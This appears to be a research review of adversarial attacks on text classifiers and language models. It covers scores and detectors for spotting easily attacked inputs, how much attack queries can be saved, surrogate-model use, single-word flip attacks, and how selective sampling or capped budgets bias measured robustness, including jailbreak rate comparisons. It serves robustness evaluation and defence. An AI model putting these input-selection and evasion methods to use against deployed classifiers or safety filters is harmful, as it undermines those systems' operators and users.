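where w_i is the weight of that component and p is the probability of the correct label. A component therefore counts as zero when |w_i| is less than τ / (1 − p). If τ is 0.001, the cut-off is 0.01 for an input with p = 0.9, but 1 for an input with p = 0.999. The more confident the classifier is, the more zeros there are, and the further the input lies from the point where the answer changes.

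On these assumptions, the percentage ranks inputs in the same order as plain confidence, apart from ties. In a deep network, unlike a linear one, each component matters more for some inputs than for others, and any advantage over confidence must come from this difference. The most important test of this score is therefore a comparison with plain confidence.

On average, the inputs with the lowest percentages were 34.5% more susceptible to attack than randomly chosen ones. If that is a relative increase in the success rate, and the average number of queries per attack stays the same, the attacker needs about 26% fewer queries per success. That would be a useful reduction, but far smaller than a perfect selector achieves in the invented pool. The percentages also transferred between models with different designs, so an attacker can compute them on a surrogate model.

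Karunanayake and colleagues then used the score to filter inputs before an attack. On average, their method outperformed a standard surrogate-based attack by 44.9% and a standard query-based attack by 30.4%. The filtering helped most when the attacker could make only small changes. In text attacks, too, skipping failures saves the most under strict limits. The gains appear to be in success rates, so they don't translate directly into queries saved. The abstract doesn't name the datasets or indicate that they included text.

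The score depends on inputs that can change by small amounts, as pixels do. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization* (2018) points out that gradient-based attacks of this kind no longer apply directly to text. One can still compute gradients for a transformer's token vectors and count the zeros, but an attacker can't nudge those vectors freely. Replacing a word means jumping from its vector v to the vector v′ of a permitted substitute, which changes the loss by roughly

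g · (v′ − v).

A text with hardly any zero gradients could still be safe from attack if none of the permitted synonyms lies in a direction useful to the attacker. A better score for a text might be the largest value of g · (v′ − v) over all permitted substitutes. An attacker could compute it with one gradient pass on a surrogate, but Karunanayake and colleagues tested a different score.

### Results on text

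No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to test this idea directly. A direct test would rank unaltered texts from most to least promising, attack a BERT-size classifier or a large language model in that order, and compare the number of queries used with the number used in random order. Some studies train detectors to predict which texts are attackable, and others divide a budget among prompts for large models, but neither group makes exactly this comparison.

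The closest text experiment is in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026). They targeted FinBERT, a version of BERT that classifies financial sentences as positive, negative or neutral. They drew 200 sentences whose sentiment all the human annotators agreed on, kept those that FinBERT classified correctly, and generated up to 40 paraphrases of each. After they discarded unusable paraphrases, 185 sentences remained, with a median of 35 paraphrases each.

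Their score improves on the ordinary margin by taking account of how easily paraphrases move the model:

Z = γ / √Σ

Here γ is the sentence's distance, inside the model, from the point where FinBERT's answer changes, and √Σ is the furthest that paraphrasing can push the sentence in that direction for a given change in meaning. A separate sentence encoder measures the change in meaning. If two sentences have the same γ but paraphrasing hardly moves one of them inside FinBERT, that one gets a higher Z and should be harder to attack.

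The score Z predicted quite well which sentences would flip. Given one sentence that flipped within a moderate change of meaning and one that did not, Z ranked the pair correctly 91% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Among the sentences that flipped at all, Z's rank correlation with the size of the smallest change needed was 0.58, where 1 is a perfect match. Z is therefore better at separating vulnerable sentences from resistant ones than at ordering the vulnerable ones, and separating them matters more in a pool like the invented one.

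This version of Z doesn't save queries, however, because Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari compute it from FinBERT's internal response to the same paraphrases they use to test it. To compute Z for a sentence, an attacker would have to run about 35 paraphrases through the target, and could then just check whether any had changed the answer. The experiment is good evidence that texts differ in a measurable way, but a practical selector would have to get a similar score from a surrogate or from far fewer queries.

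Ghosh and Rusert's rule for choosing a search method from the classifier's confidence in each review failed. Confidence could still work for choosing which texts to attack, because predicting whether an attack will succeed is easier than predicting how many words it must change. But the failure makes it risky to assume that the large savings on CIFAR10 would carry over to film reviews.

Some recent research on text attacks optimises the order of attacks rather than the order of texts. Chen and colleagues test sequences of attack methods on a local dataset and a local model, pick the sequence that best combines a high success rate with few changed words, and then run it on every text against the real target. An attacker could add input selection with little extra work, because the local trials also record which texts had their labels flipped. Ranking new texts by their similarity to these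 texts would need no queries to the target.

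## The case for attacking a random sample

Attacking the most promising texts first yields more adversarial examples per query, but the success rate on those texts is a poor estimate of how often the attack works on ordinary ones. In the invented pool of 200 easy and 800 hard texts, the attack succeeds on 51% of all texts. If a selector picks 200 texts, half of them easy, the attack succeeds on 67.5% of those. A better selector would make the estimate worse, and with a perfect one the success rate would be 95%.

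Selection can also create a difference between two models that are equally easy to attack. Suppose that models A and B both have this mix of easy and hard texts, and a tester picks texts for each model by ranking them on that model's confidence. If all the texts picked for B are easy, but only half of those picked for A are, the tester measures an attack success rate of 95% for B and 67.5% for A. B looks much weaker, although an attack on the whole pool would succeed on 51% of texts for both models.

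*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats a success rate as an estimate for some population of inputs, much as a survival rate in a medical trial is an estimate for a population of patients. It argues that two rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities and each estimate is accurate. Its evidence comes from jailbreaks of chat models, where badly chosen prompts can make a rate almost meaningless. One study reported success rates of over 80% against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on ten prompts that supposedly broke OpenAI's rules on political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues read the prompts and found that one clearly broke the rules, seven were borderline and two broke no rule.

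### The usual practice

Most researchers who attack text classifiers draw a fixed number of texts at random from a public dataset, often 1,000. Belde and colleagues drew 1,000 from each of their four datasets and used the same texts for every combination of attack and model. For a success rate r measured on n texts, the standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is

standard error = √(r(1 − r) / n).

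At a rate of 51%, this is 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 texts and 5 points with 100.

Comparisons between attacks are more precise when the attacks run on the same texts. Suppose one attack succeeds on 560 of 1,000 texts and another on 510. If the attacks ran on separate samples, the standard error of the 5-point difference would be 2.2 points. If they ran on the same sample, only the texts on which their results differ would add to the error. If only the first attack succeeded on 80 texts and only the second on 30, the standard error would be 1.0 point. Separate samples would have to be more than four times as large to match that.

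A random sample still describes only the collection it came from. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) attacked several reward models, which score chatbot answers during training. They first removed every prompt on which any of the models already preferred a worse answer, then attacked all the models on the same 100 prompts drawn from the rest. This makes the comparison between models fair, but the success rates apply only to prompts that every model handled correctly, which are probably harder to attack than average.

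### Ambiguous and mislabelled texts

A model's confidence may be low because the text itself is unclear. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) showed people unaltered reviews, and they chose the dataset's label only 88.78% of the time. Some participants were probably careless, but some reviews must have been ambiguous or mislabeled. A classifier is likely to be unsure about many of the same reviews, so an attacker who starts with the lowest-confidence texts would select them.

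Mislabelled texts distort the success rate. The rate covers only texts where the model's prediction matches the dataset's label, so it includes a mislabelled text only if the model makes the same mistake as the dataset. An attack that then changes the prediction to the right answer counts as a success. Suppose a pool of 1,000 texts contains 20 like this, and 15 of them are among the 100 texts with the lowest confidence. They would make up 2% of a random sample on average, but 15% of a sample consisting of those 100 texts.

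This problem is fairly easy to fix if the selected set is small, because people can check the labels of 100 or 200 texts before the attack. The biased success rate needs a different fix.

### Weighting the results

Sampling theory allows a tester to favour some texts and still estimate the rate for the whole pool. The tester attacks some texts from the selected group and some from the rest, then weights each group's success rate by its share of the pool:

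overall rate = Σ W_h r_h

Here W_h is the share of the pool in group h, and r_h is the success rate in that group. In the invented pool, the selected 200 texts have a rate of 67.5%. The other 800 include 100 easy and 700 hard texts, and attacks on them would succeed 46.9% of the time. The weighted rate is

0.2 × 67.5% + 0.8 × 46.9% = 51%.

The tester doesn't have to attack all 800 of the unselected texts. If n_h is the number of texts attacked in each group, the standard error is approximately

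√(Σ W_h² r_h(1 − r_h) / n_h).

A developer who has already attacked all 200 selected texts knows that group's success rate exactly, so only the other 800 texts add any error. Attacking a random 64 of those 800 gives a standard error of just under 5 points for the whole pool, about the same as attacking a random 100 from the whole pool. The 64 attacks take about 34,400 queries, while a separate random sample of 100 would take 50,000. If the developer has used 70,000 queries to collect adversarial examples, 34,400 more is reasonable for a usable success rate.

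A tester who only wants the rate gains much less from selection. If half of the selector's picks are easy, the best division of attacks between its picks and the other texts needs only about 3% fewer queries than a random sample of equal precision. A perfect selector would save about 19%. A poor division can reduce precision. Attacking 50 texts from each group uses 11% fewer queries than attacking 100 texts at random, but the standard error rises from 5.0 to 5.8 points because the group with 80% of the pool gets only half of the attacks.

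The weights are valid only if the tester divides the pool by a fixed rule before the attacks and draws at random within each group. If the tester attacks none of the unselected texts, no weighting can recover the overall rate.

### Small budgets and false robustness

Random sampling doesn't remove the bias from stopping attacks early. If a tester gives up on every text in the invented pool after 100 queries, the measured success rate is 19% instead of 51%. The same 100,000 queries would cover full attacks on about 200 random texts. The capped attack's standard error is only 1.2 points, compared with 3.5 for the full one, but its result greatly understates how often a persistent attacker would succeed.

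Tamber and colleagues measured this effect on retrievers, the models that find passages to match a search query. The attack takes an irrelevant passage and makes small random edits, such as deleting characters or swapping words, until the retriever ranks the passage first. They compared two sizes of search. The smaller keeps the best 8 versions of the passage at each step, tries 8 edits to each, and runs for up to 128 steps. The larger keeps 16 versions, tries 16 edits to each, and runs for up to 512 steps, so it can test 16 times as many versions.

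| Retriever | Success, up to 8,192 candidates | Success, up to 131,072 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.2% | 99.7% |
| Adversarial training | 9.3% | 78.0% |

Adversarial training appears to cut the attack success rate by 87% with the smaller search, but by only 22% with the larger one. It did make the retriever harder to attack, raising the average number of steps from 63 to 263, but the smaller search made the retriever look nearly immune. Tamber and colleagues call this a "false sense of robustness". The edited passages are often gibberish, so the exact figures don't apply to synonym attacks on classifiers.

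Unequal budgets can also make one attack look better than another. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a comparison in which a new jailbreak succeeded on 89% of prompts and GCG on 31%. The new method had 392 chances per prompt to get a harmful answer, and GCG had one. Even if each attempt had only a 1% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 392 attempts would be 1 − 0.99^392, or 98%.

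### Successes that change the meaning

A measured success rate can also be too high because some of the altered texts no longer mean the same thing as the originals. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) asked people whether two well-known attacks preserved the meaning of reviews, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and an earlier genetic attack 2.70, both below 4, the score for "agree". In one review, TextFooler changed a "surprisingly romantic ride" to a "surprisingly sappy motorbike". A grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of the genetic attack's.

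Morris and colleagues then tightened TextFooler's similarity rules until people on average roughly agreed that its changes preserved the meaning, and added a grammar check. Across five datasets, success rates against BERT fell from 85–95% to 5–15%. On short film reviews, the rate fell from 86.6% to 10.6%. The stricter similarity rule for swapped words had the largest effect. Without it, the rate on short reviews was 52.9%, compared with 11.6% when only the grammar check was removed.

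This doesn't mean that nearly nine in ten of the original successes were invalid, because strict rules also reject some good synonyms, and an attack can distort a review without changing whether it is positive or negative. Dyrmishi and colleagues tested whether altered reviews keep their label, with 378 participants and more than 3,000 texts of up to 50 words. Participants gave the original label to 71.86% of the altered reviews overall, and to 85.9% of those altered by TextFooler, which is not significantly below the 88.78% for unaltered reviews. But they gave TextFooler only 2.47 on a scale from 1 to 4 for preserving meaning. A TextFooler success is therefore usually valid against a sentiment classifier, but may not be against a misinformation detector, because changing a detail can make a false claim true.

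Other attacks did much worse. Participants gave the original label to only 55.4% of the reviews altered by BAE or CLARE, not much better than guessing. Limiting an attack to changing only a few words may not help, because Dyrmishi and colleagues found no link between the share of words changed and whether people still chose the original label.

Later studies confirm that automatic checks miss many bad substitutions. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) finds that four widely used substitution methods propose many words that are ungrammatical or change the meaning, partly because methods based on WordNet ignore which sense of a word the sentence uses. In the misinformation competition, judges decided that only 11% of the adversarial examples from Lewoniewski and colleagues preserved the meaning. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems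 to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) reports that only 7% of another team's judged examples preserved the meaning, while 63% changed it and 30% made no sense. However, all of these examples came from one dataset, and 96% targeted an adversarially trained model, which may have resisted most of the milder changes.

### Which goals selection serves

Developers need a random sample or a weighted estimate to measure a model's robustness, even if they care only about the worst case. *Reliability Testing for Natural Language Processing Systems* (Tan, Joty and colleagues, 2021) proposes a worst-case test that finds the most damaging version of each text and then averages the scores over the whole dataset. The result reflects the worst way to alter each text, but not the worst set of texts the model could receive.

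Selecting which texts to attack makes much more sense when the goal is to find failures. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt testing that aims only to produce examples of bad behaviour, and compare such testing to an "existence proof". A valid adversarial example shows that a model can fail, however the tester found it. Testers should still check selected examples for ambiguity and changed meaning, as they should with random ones.

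The safest way to compare attacks is to run them on the same random texts under the same constraints. TextFooler had seemed more successful than the genetic attack, but when Morris and colleagues ran both searches under TextFooler's constraints on the same 1,000 short reviews, the genetic search had the higher success rate, 95.0% to 91.1%. Under the strict constraints it led by only 12.0% to 10.6%, which could be due to chance. Selecting texts could even reverse a ranking. BinarySelect used fewer queries per success than greedy search when an attack could change only a few words, but more when it could change any number. A sample of easy texts, which need few changes, would therefore probably favour BinarySelect.

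Whether selection helps adversarial training is less clear. Training examples don't have to represent ordinary texts, so choosing texts that are easy to attack could provide more training data for the same number of queries. But those examples may all expose the same few weaknesses. The closest evidence from text comes from filtering finished examples. For *TaeBench*, Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues (2024) generated 936,742 altered toxic comments that fooled toxicity detectors. They then removed duplicates and comments that were ungrammatical, unnaturally worded or no longer toxic, which left 28%. In samples checked by people, 88.5% of the comments were still toxic before filtering and 94.2% after.

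They then trained DistilBERT and Detoxify, an existing toxicity detector, on different versions of the data. The last column shows how often DistilBERT misclassified altered harmless comments as toxic.

| Examples added to training | Success against DistilBERT | Success against Detoxify | False alarms, DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 54.3% | 56.4% |
| Unfiltered | 16.6% | 22.9% | 76.3% |
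| Filtered | 14.6% | 23.3% | 75.1% |
| Filtered, plus altered harmless comments | 12.7% | 22.8% | 65.5% |

Training on adversarial examples produced nearly all of the improvement. Filtering the examples lowered the attack success rate by another two points for DistilBERT and didn't help Detoxify.

Zhu and colleagues tested the trained models on a fixed collection of altered comments, which is easier to resist than a new search. Morris and colleagues trained BERT on adversarial film reviews and then attacked it again. They found no significant change in robustness, whether the training examples were the 7,382 made under TextFooler's usual rules or the 825 made under the strict ones.

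A developer can also weight the examples. Tamber and colleagues varied the weight of adversarial training relative to ordinary training in a reward model. As they raised the weight from the lowest setting to the highest, the success rate of random edits fell from 87.3% to 29.7%, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary answers. But attacks that used a language model to suggest replacement words still succeeded 95% of the time. They used the same weight for every text, so they did not test whether vulnerable texts should count for more.

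A developer who selects texts to save queries can use the sampling weights to restore the pool's original mix for training. If the developer attacks all 200 selected texts and 64 of the other 800, each of the 64 would count 12.5 times as much as a selected text. Training would then depend heavily on those 64 texts, so a mediocre selector may not be worth using.

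## Whether easily attacked texts can be recognised in advance

Choosing which texts to attack helps only if the easy ones can be recognised beforehand. In 2023, Raina and Gales trained a detector to recognise vulnerable texts and tested it on real data. The detector was useful for a model that was not used in its training, but it failed when the attack method was new.

### Attackability as the smallest successful change

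Raina and Gales measure how easy a text is to attack by the size of the smallest change that works. For a text x and a model F, this is

δ(x) = min G(x, x̃), over all x̃ in A with F(x̃) ≠ F(x).

Let δ be the distance between a text and the closest permitted altered version that successfully attacks the model. With TextFooler as the attack, a text is attackable if δ is below 0.15 and robust if δ is above 0.35. For example, if three reviews have δ values of 0.08, 0.22 and 0.40, the first is attackable, the second is neither and the third is robust.

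A text counts as attackable only if a small enough change fools the model, which is a much stricter test than whether TextFooler succeeds. Under its usual limits, TextFooler changes the prediction for 76.1% of the short film reviews that ELECTRA, one of the models in the study, classifies correctly, but most of these successes need changes too large to qualify. The measured δ is an upper limit on the size of change needed, because a greedy search can miss smaller changes that work. Some texts without the attackable label therefore probably deserve it.

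### A detector for an unseen model

The study uses two sets of texts: SST, which contains short film reviews, and a Twitter collection that sorts tweets into six emotions. It uses four transformers with about 110 million parameters each. The detector learns from BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa, and ELECTRA serves as the unseen target. The procedure has four steps:

1. Attack 872 reviews and 2,000 tweets with TextFooler on each of the three known models, and record the smallest successful change.
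2. For each known model, train a small network to predict whether a text is attackable. Its input is h, the vector that the model's last layer produces for the unaltered text.
3. Run each new text through the three known models and average the three predictions.
4. Attack the new texts on ELECTRA to see whether the predictions were right.

The small network has a single hidden layer of 768 units and computes

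p(attackable) = σ(W₁ σ(W₀ h)),

where W₀ and W₁ are learned weights and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The detector sends no queries to ELECTRA. Raina and Gales compare it with ELECTRA's own confidence, which takes one query per text, and with the average confidence of the three known models, which takes none.

Each method is scored with F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the picked texts that are attackable, and recall is the share of all attackable texts that the method picks.

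F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a pool contains 80 attackable texts and a method picks 100 texts, 40 of them attackable, its precision is 0.4 (40/100), its recall is 0.5 (40/80) and its F1 is 0.44. The table compares the detector with ELECTRA's own confidence.

| Texts to find | SST: confidence | SST: detector | Twitter: confidence | Twitter: detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
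| Attackable on ELECTRA | 0.244 | 0.461 | 0.457 | 0.516 |
| Attackable on all four models | 0.103 | 0.281 | 0.299 | 0.435 |
| Attackable on ELECTRA but not on all of the other three | 0.165 | 0.130 | 0.220 | 0.236 |
| Attackable on ELECTRA alone | 0.038 | 0.052 | 0.062 | 0.055 |

The detector does far better on the first two rows, especially on SST. Raina and Gales write that it does best in every setting, but confidence beats it in two of the eight comparisons. Both of these comparisons test for texts that are attackable on ELECTRA but not on every known model, and training the detector on those other models gives it little information for finding such texts. For finding robust texts, the detector's advantage over ELECTRA's confidence is small on SST (0.476 against 0.448) and larger on Twitter (0.220 against 0.099).

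### A rule that knows nothing

An F1 score is hard to judge on its own, because a rule with no knowledge at all can score quite well. Suppose a share p of the texts is attackable and a rule simply labels every text attackable. Its recall is 1 and its precision is p, so

F1 = 2p / (1 + p).

Labelling every text attackable gives an F1 score of 2p / (1 + p), where p is the proportion of texts that are attackable. This score is 0.18 when 10% of texts are attackable and 0.57 when 40% are. Raina and Gales report each method's score at its best threshold, and one available threshold labels every text attackable, so no method should score below the score from doing so. A reported score of F therefore means that p is at most F / (2 − F).

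ELECTRA's confidence scores 0.244 on SST, so at most 13.9% of the reviews are attackable. If the share is exactly 13.9%, confidence is no better than the rule of labelling every review attackable. Confidence seems to be little better than this rule, since ELECTRA's confidence and the average confidence of the other three models score almost the same (0.244 and 0.243 on SST, and 0.457 for both on Twitter). Two different rankings would rarely agree so closely unless the best threshold for both labelled nearly everything attackable. This is an inference from the published scores, and the study does not test it.

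The shares implied by the confidence scores are also consistent with each other. On SST, they are 5.4% for reviews attackable on all four models and 9.0% for those attackable on ELECTRA but not on all the others. These two groups include every review attackable on ELECTRA, and their sum of 14.4% is close to the implied total of 13.9%. On Twitter, the sum is 29.9% and the implied total is 29.6%.

The detector's score of only 0.130 in the third row for SST doesn't fit with this group being 9.0% of the reviews, because it would mean that the group is at most 7.0%. In that case the rule would score at most 0.22 in the first row, and confidence would score slightly higher.

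A precision-recall curve would give a better check, because it plots precision against recall at every threshold, and random picks produce a flat line at p. Raina and Gales compare the two methods' curves with each other but not with that line, so whether confidence beats random picks remains open. For texts that are attackable on all four models, the detector's curve stays above the confidence curve over a large range of thresholds, so its advantage doesn't depend on a single threshold.

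The detector itself clearly beats the rule on SST. Recall can't exceed 1, so its F1 of 0.461 implies a precision of at least 30%, more than twice the share of attackable reviews in the pool. On Twitter, the same calculation gives a precision of at least 35%, compared with an attackable share of at most 30% in the pool, so the guaranteed improvement is small.

F1 is also a poor measure for an attacker, who may want only the top few texts. Suppose 139 of 1,000 reviews are attackable, and the 100 ranked highest include 28 of them. Choosing those 100 gives the attacker twice the hit rate of random selection, but an F1 of only 0.234, slightly worse than the rule's 0.244. Confidence could therefore be more useful for choosing a small batch than these scores suggest. Measuring precision among the first 5 or 10% of texts would test this directly.

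### Easy for one attack, hard for another

Raina and Gales then tested whether a detector trained on TextFooler attacks could find texts vulnerable to BAE. They lowered the threshold for "attackable" to 0.03 because they measure BAE's changes only by the distance between sentences, whereas TextFooler's changes must also stay within a limit on the distance between words. On texts attackable on all four models, the detector and both kinds of confidence each scored 0.555 on SST and either 0.582 or 0.583 on Twitter.

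Three unrelated methods would score almost identically, as these do, if all of them did best by labelling every text attackable. The implied shares of attackable texts are 38% and 41%. The detector is no better than confidence, and on this reading neither improves, at its best F1, on a rule that ignores the text. However, with so many attackable texts, F1 is even less sensitive to a good ranking at the top. A method whose first 100 picks included 77 attackable reviews, twice the average rate, would have an F1 of only 0.32 at that point.

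The rankings give firmer evidence. Raina and Gales ranked the validation texts by the smallest successful change, once for TextFooler and once for BAE, and calculated the rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. It was between 0.059 and 0.165 on SST and between 0.026 and 0.087 on Twitter. Knowing which texts are easy for TextFooler therefore barely helps to predict which are easy for BAE.

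They attribute the disagreement between attacks to the different changes each one permits. TextFooler looks for words with similar vectors, PWWS takes synonyms from WordNet, and BAE uses words that BERT predicts would fit the sentence. For "a gripping ending", TextFooler might find only "riveting", which doesn't change the label, while BAE might find "abrupt", which does. Some of the disagreement may also come from measuring the two attacks' changes differently, and from greedy searches that miss the smallest change.

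Success rates on SST under each attack's usual limits seem to support the explanation. The last row of the table is a calculation of how many reviews at least one attack would flip if the attacks succeeded independently of each other.

| Attack | BERT | XLNet | RoBERTa | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 80.7% | 79.1% | 85.4% | 76.1% |
| BAE | 63.9% | 60.8% | 65.3% | 60.7% |
| PWWS | 78.2% | 70.8% | 74.9% | 73.3% |
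| Improved genetic attack | 80.6% | 74.4% | 77.0% | 73.9% |
| At least one of the four | 96.1% | 98.1% | 98.0% | 97.3% |
| At least one, if unconnected | 99.7% | 99.4% | 99.7% | 99.3% |

Raina and Gales are largely right that different attacks work on different texts. Combining all four attacks on BERT succeeds 96.1% of the time. That rate would be 99.7% if the attacks succeeded independently, and only 80.7%, the same as TextFooler alone, if the same reviews were hard for every attack. Still, more reviews resist all four attacks than chance predicts. BERT classifies about 1,670 of the test reviews correctly, and all four attacks fail on about 65 of them, compared with the five expected by chance. On the other models, the number of reviews that resist every attack is three to seven times what chance predicts.

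The detector had limited success in identifying texts that resist attack on every model. On SST, it scored 0.250 for reviews robust to BAE on all four models, compared with 0.129 for the known models' average confidence. On Twitter, every method scored close to zero. An attacker could therefore use such a detector to avoid the most robust reviews even when the attack is new, though the evidence for this comes from only one dataset.

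When TextFooler failed against BERT on a review, at least one of the other three attacks succeeded 80% of the time. An attacker with several methods who gave up on a text after one failed would therefore miss many possible successes, although trying the others takes more queries.

Agreement between models is much stronger. If the shares implied by the confidence scores are roughly right, about 39% of the reviews and 59% of the tweets that are attackable on ELECTRA are also attackable on BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa. If each model had about 14% attackable reviews, distributed independently of the other models, the figure for reviews would be about 0.3%. This overlap is why the detector can work on a model it was not trained on. However, all four models are the same size and learned each task from the same training texts, which probably makes them agree more than two unrelated services would.

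### The price of the labels

Raina and Gales don't measure how many queries their detector would save. They never attack texts in the order it suggests, and they don't report whether attackable texts take fewer queries than others. The saving can be roughly estimated for an attacker who accepts only changes below the 0.15 threshold, assuming every attack takes the same number of queries. On SST, raising the share of attackable texts from at most 14% to at least 30% would cut the queries per success by more than half. On Twitter, the reduction would be at least about 15%. An attacker who accepts TextFooler's usual limits already succeeds on 76% of reviews against ELECTRA, so has far fewer failures to avoid.

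These savings must be weighed against the queries needed to label the training data. Attacking 872 reviews on three models takes 2,616 attacks. Guo and colleagues and Jin and colleagues found that TextFooler uses 110 to 166 queries per attack on short reviews, which gives a total of roughly 290,000 to 430,000 queries. The 2,000 tweets would need between 660,000 and a million if tweets take about as many queries as reviews. Finding the smallest change may also mean repeating each attack under tighter limits. With ten limits and no reuse of earlier results, the totals would be ten times as high.

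The attacker runs the three known models on their own computer, so none of these queries goes to the target. Whether the computing is worthwhile depends on the target's size. One round of labelling on SST takes as much computing as about 36 attacks of the same length on an 8-billion-parameter model, which is little for someone who plans hundreds. If the target is as small as BERT, the same labelling is equivalent to 2,616 attacks. Even a detector that halved the computing per success would then save more than the labelling used only on a job that would otherwise take more than 5,000 attacks, nearly three times the number of reviews in the SST test set.

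### What image researchers can see

Raina and Gales report that the detector in their earlier image study, *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples* (2023), still did better than confidence when the attack was unfamiliar. This fits their explanation, since image attacks generally change pixel values by small amounts and so can reach much the same altered images, while text attacks choose from different lists of words. A detector's success on images is therefore weak evidence that a similar one would work for text.

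Image researchers have even found a measure of attackability that needs no classifier. Liang, Liu and Pun (2026), in *OTI*, noticed that images with small objects and weak textures are easier to attack. Their score is

OTI = (1/n) Σ m_i |t_i|,

where n is the number of pixel values, t_i is the strength of the texture at value i according to a standard edge filter, and m_i is 1 inside the main object and 0 elsewhere. A green snake that fills the frame in sharp detail gets a high score and should resist attack. They suggest that a small or blurred object gives a classifier less to work with, so the image starts closer to the point where the answer changes.

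One study ranked 50,000 ImageNet photographs by a score meant to predict how easily they could be attacked, altered them to fool one classifier, and tested the results on others. The tenth with the lowest scores had an average success rate 13.39 percentage points higher than random photographs. The gain was 6.79 points when the attack had to produce a particular wrong label, and 12.24 points against models with adversarial training. These gains are useful but moderate. If random photographs succeeded half the time, a rise of 13.39 points would cut the attempts per success by about a fifth. The score also requires a separate program to find the main object in each photograph, so it still depends partly on a model.

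Liang, Liu and Pun say their measure is limited to images and leave an equivalent for text to future research. *Geometry matters* (2020) offers a possible starting point by ranking texts by how sharply a classifier's probabilities respond to small changes in its input. The most sensitive film reviews mixed positive and negative words, and replacing one or two words by hand changed their predicted label. The least sensitive were plainly positive. An attacker could count positive and negative words without any model, but the substitutions in the paper were picked by hand and included antonyms, so they don't show that such a count would predict the success of attacks that use synonyms.

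### Predicting from the training data

A tester can also predict how vulnerable a classifier will be overall. Dang, Le and Le (2024), in *A Curious Case of Searching for the Correlation between Training Data*, describe each training dataset with 13 numbers, such as the average text length, the number of different words, the number of labels and how far apart texts with different labels lie. A random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees, uses these numbers to predict the average success rate of four text attacks on a model trained on that data.

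For BERT, the predictions were off by an average of 3.7 percentage points on new samples from familiar text collections and 4.5 points on unfamiliar collections. When the forest learned from three types of model and predicted for a fourth, its average error was 4.5 to 7.5 points. Models tended to be less robust when the data had more labels and more robust when it had a larger vocabulary. Predictions were poor for data with more than ten labels.

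Dang and colleagues report that this prediction is 30 to 193 times faster than training a model and attacking it. In their example, the prediction took 153 seconds and the ordinary procedure took 4,808, with 97% of that time spent on the attacks. These times exclude building the predictor, which has to learn from datasets that have already been through the ordinary procedure. At 80 minutes each, a hundred such datasets would take about five and a half days.

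The method predicts a single attack success rate for a whole dataset, so it can't be used to choose which texts to attack. But a company with twenty classifiers could use it to attack the ones with the highest predicted success rates first. Outside attackers usually don't have the training data they would need to use it.

### Words that flip many texts

Vulnerability can also lie in particular words, in which case an attacker may not need to predict much about the text. Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024), in *Single Word Change is All You Need*, measured how many texts each word in BERT's vocabulary can flip when it replaces a single word. They build a grid with a row for each correctly classified text and a column for each word. A cell A_ij is 1 if putting word j somewhere in text i changes the answer, and 0 otherwise. The power of a word and the robustness of the classifier are then

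κ(word j) = average of A_ij over all texts

ρ = 1 − average of κ over all words.

On news topics, 95% of the words could each flip at least 6.5% of the texts, and on film reviews at least 12.4%. The most powerful 0.1% of words could flip as many as 38.7% of the news texts and 49.4% of the reviews. Inserting "online", for example, repeatedly caused business news to be classified as technology news. The value of ρ was 90.9% for news and 83.8% for reviews, so with a vocabulary of about 30,000 words, about 2,700 words would flip the average news item and nearly 4,900 would flip the average review.

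These counts don't measure whether a text keeps its meaning, so they overstate what a real attacker could do. Xu and colleagues built an attack from the 50 most powerful words and counted a success only if sentence similarity stayed above 0.8. The attack still succeeded against BERT on 82.7% of news items and 93.5% of reviews, compared with 65.2% and 72.4% for TextFooler. Human judges found that 87% of its altered news items and 93% of its altered reviews kept their original label.

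A selector adds little when 93.5% of attacks already succeed. However, the saving in queries is less certain than the success rate suggests. The attack tries words and positions until it has found 50 working changes or has no more to try, and then keeps the best. It therefore needs at least 50 queries for an ordinary text, and up to 2,150 for a news item of 43 words. Stopping at the first success would take far fewer queries, but the attack could then no longer select the most natural wording.

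Finding the powerful words also takes a lot of computation. Testing every word in every position took 197 GPU-hours for news (12 minutes per text) and 115 GPU-hours for reviews (7 minutes per text). Xu and colleagues reduce this computation by using gradients to guess which replacements will work and testing the most likely ones first. This requires white-box access, though they point out that an insider could leak the finished word list to someone without such access.

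The same grid could rank texts instead of words. Each row's average is the share of words that would flip that text, so it directly measures the text's vulnerability to this attack. Xu and colleagues combine these row averages into ρ and don't test whether a score that takes less computation could predict them.

### Confidence in large language models

The detectors above learned from models of about 110 million parameters, and nobody appears to have tested a similar one for word-swapping attacks on large language models. Several studies do test whether confidence predicts which answers will change. Most of them apply fixed edits and don't search for the most damaging one, so they show how close an answer is to changing but not how much an attacker could change it by searching.

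In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026), six models answered questions in French before and after light or heavy surface changes. The researchers divided the originally correct answers into four groups by the margin between the two most likely answers. For all six models and both levels of change, the group with the smallest margins had the most answers that became wrong.

*ProSA* (2024) found a similar pattern in three models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. The more confident a model was about a common-sense question, the less its answer depended on the prompt's wording. The paper measures confidence over a set of prompts, so an attacker who copied the method would need several queries per question.

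A reliable difference in confidence can be too small for choosing which texts to attack. *The Lou Dataset* (2024) tested German classifiers on texts reworded in gender-neutral language. On a set of toxic comments, average certainty was 89.2% for texts whose label flipped and 92.4% for the rest. The share of flips rose among the least certain predictions, but only to 15% at most. A search for the worst wording would flip more of these predictions, but also more of the confident ones.

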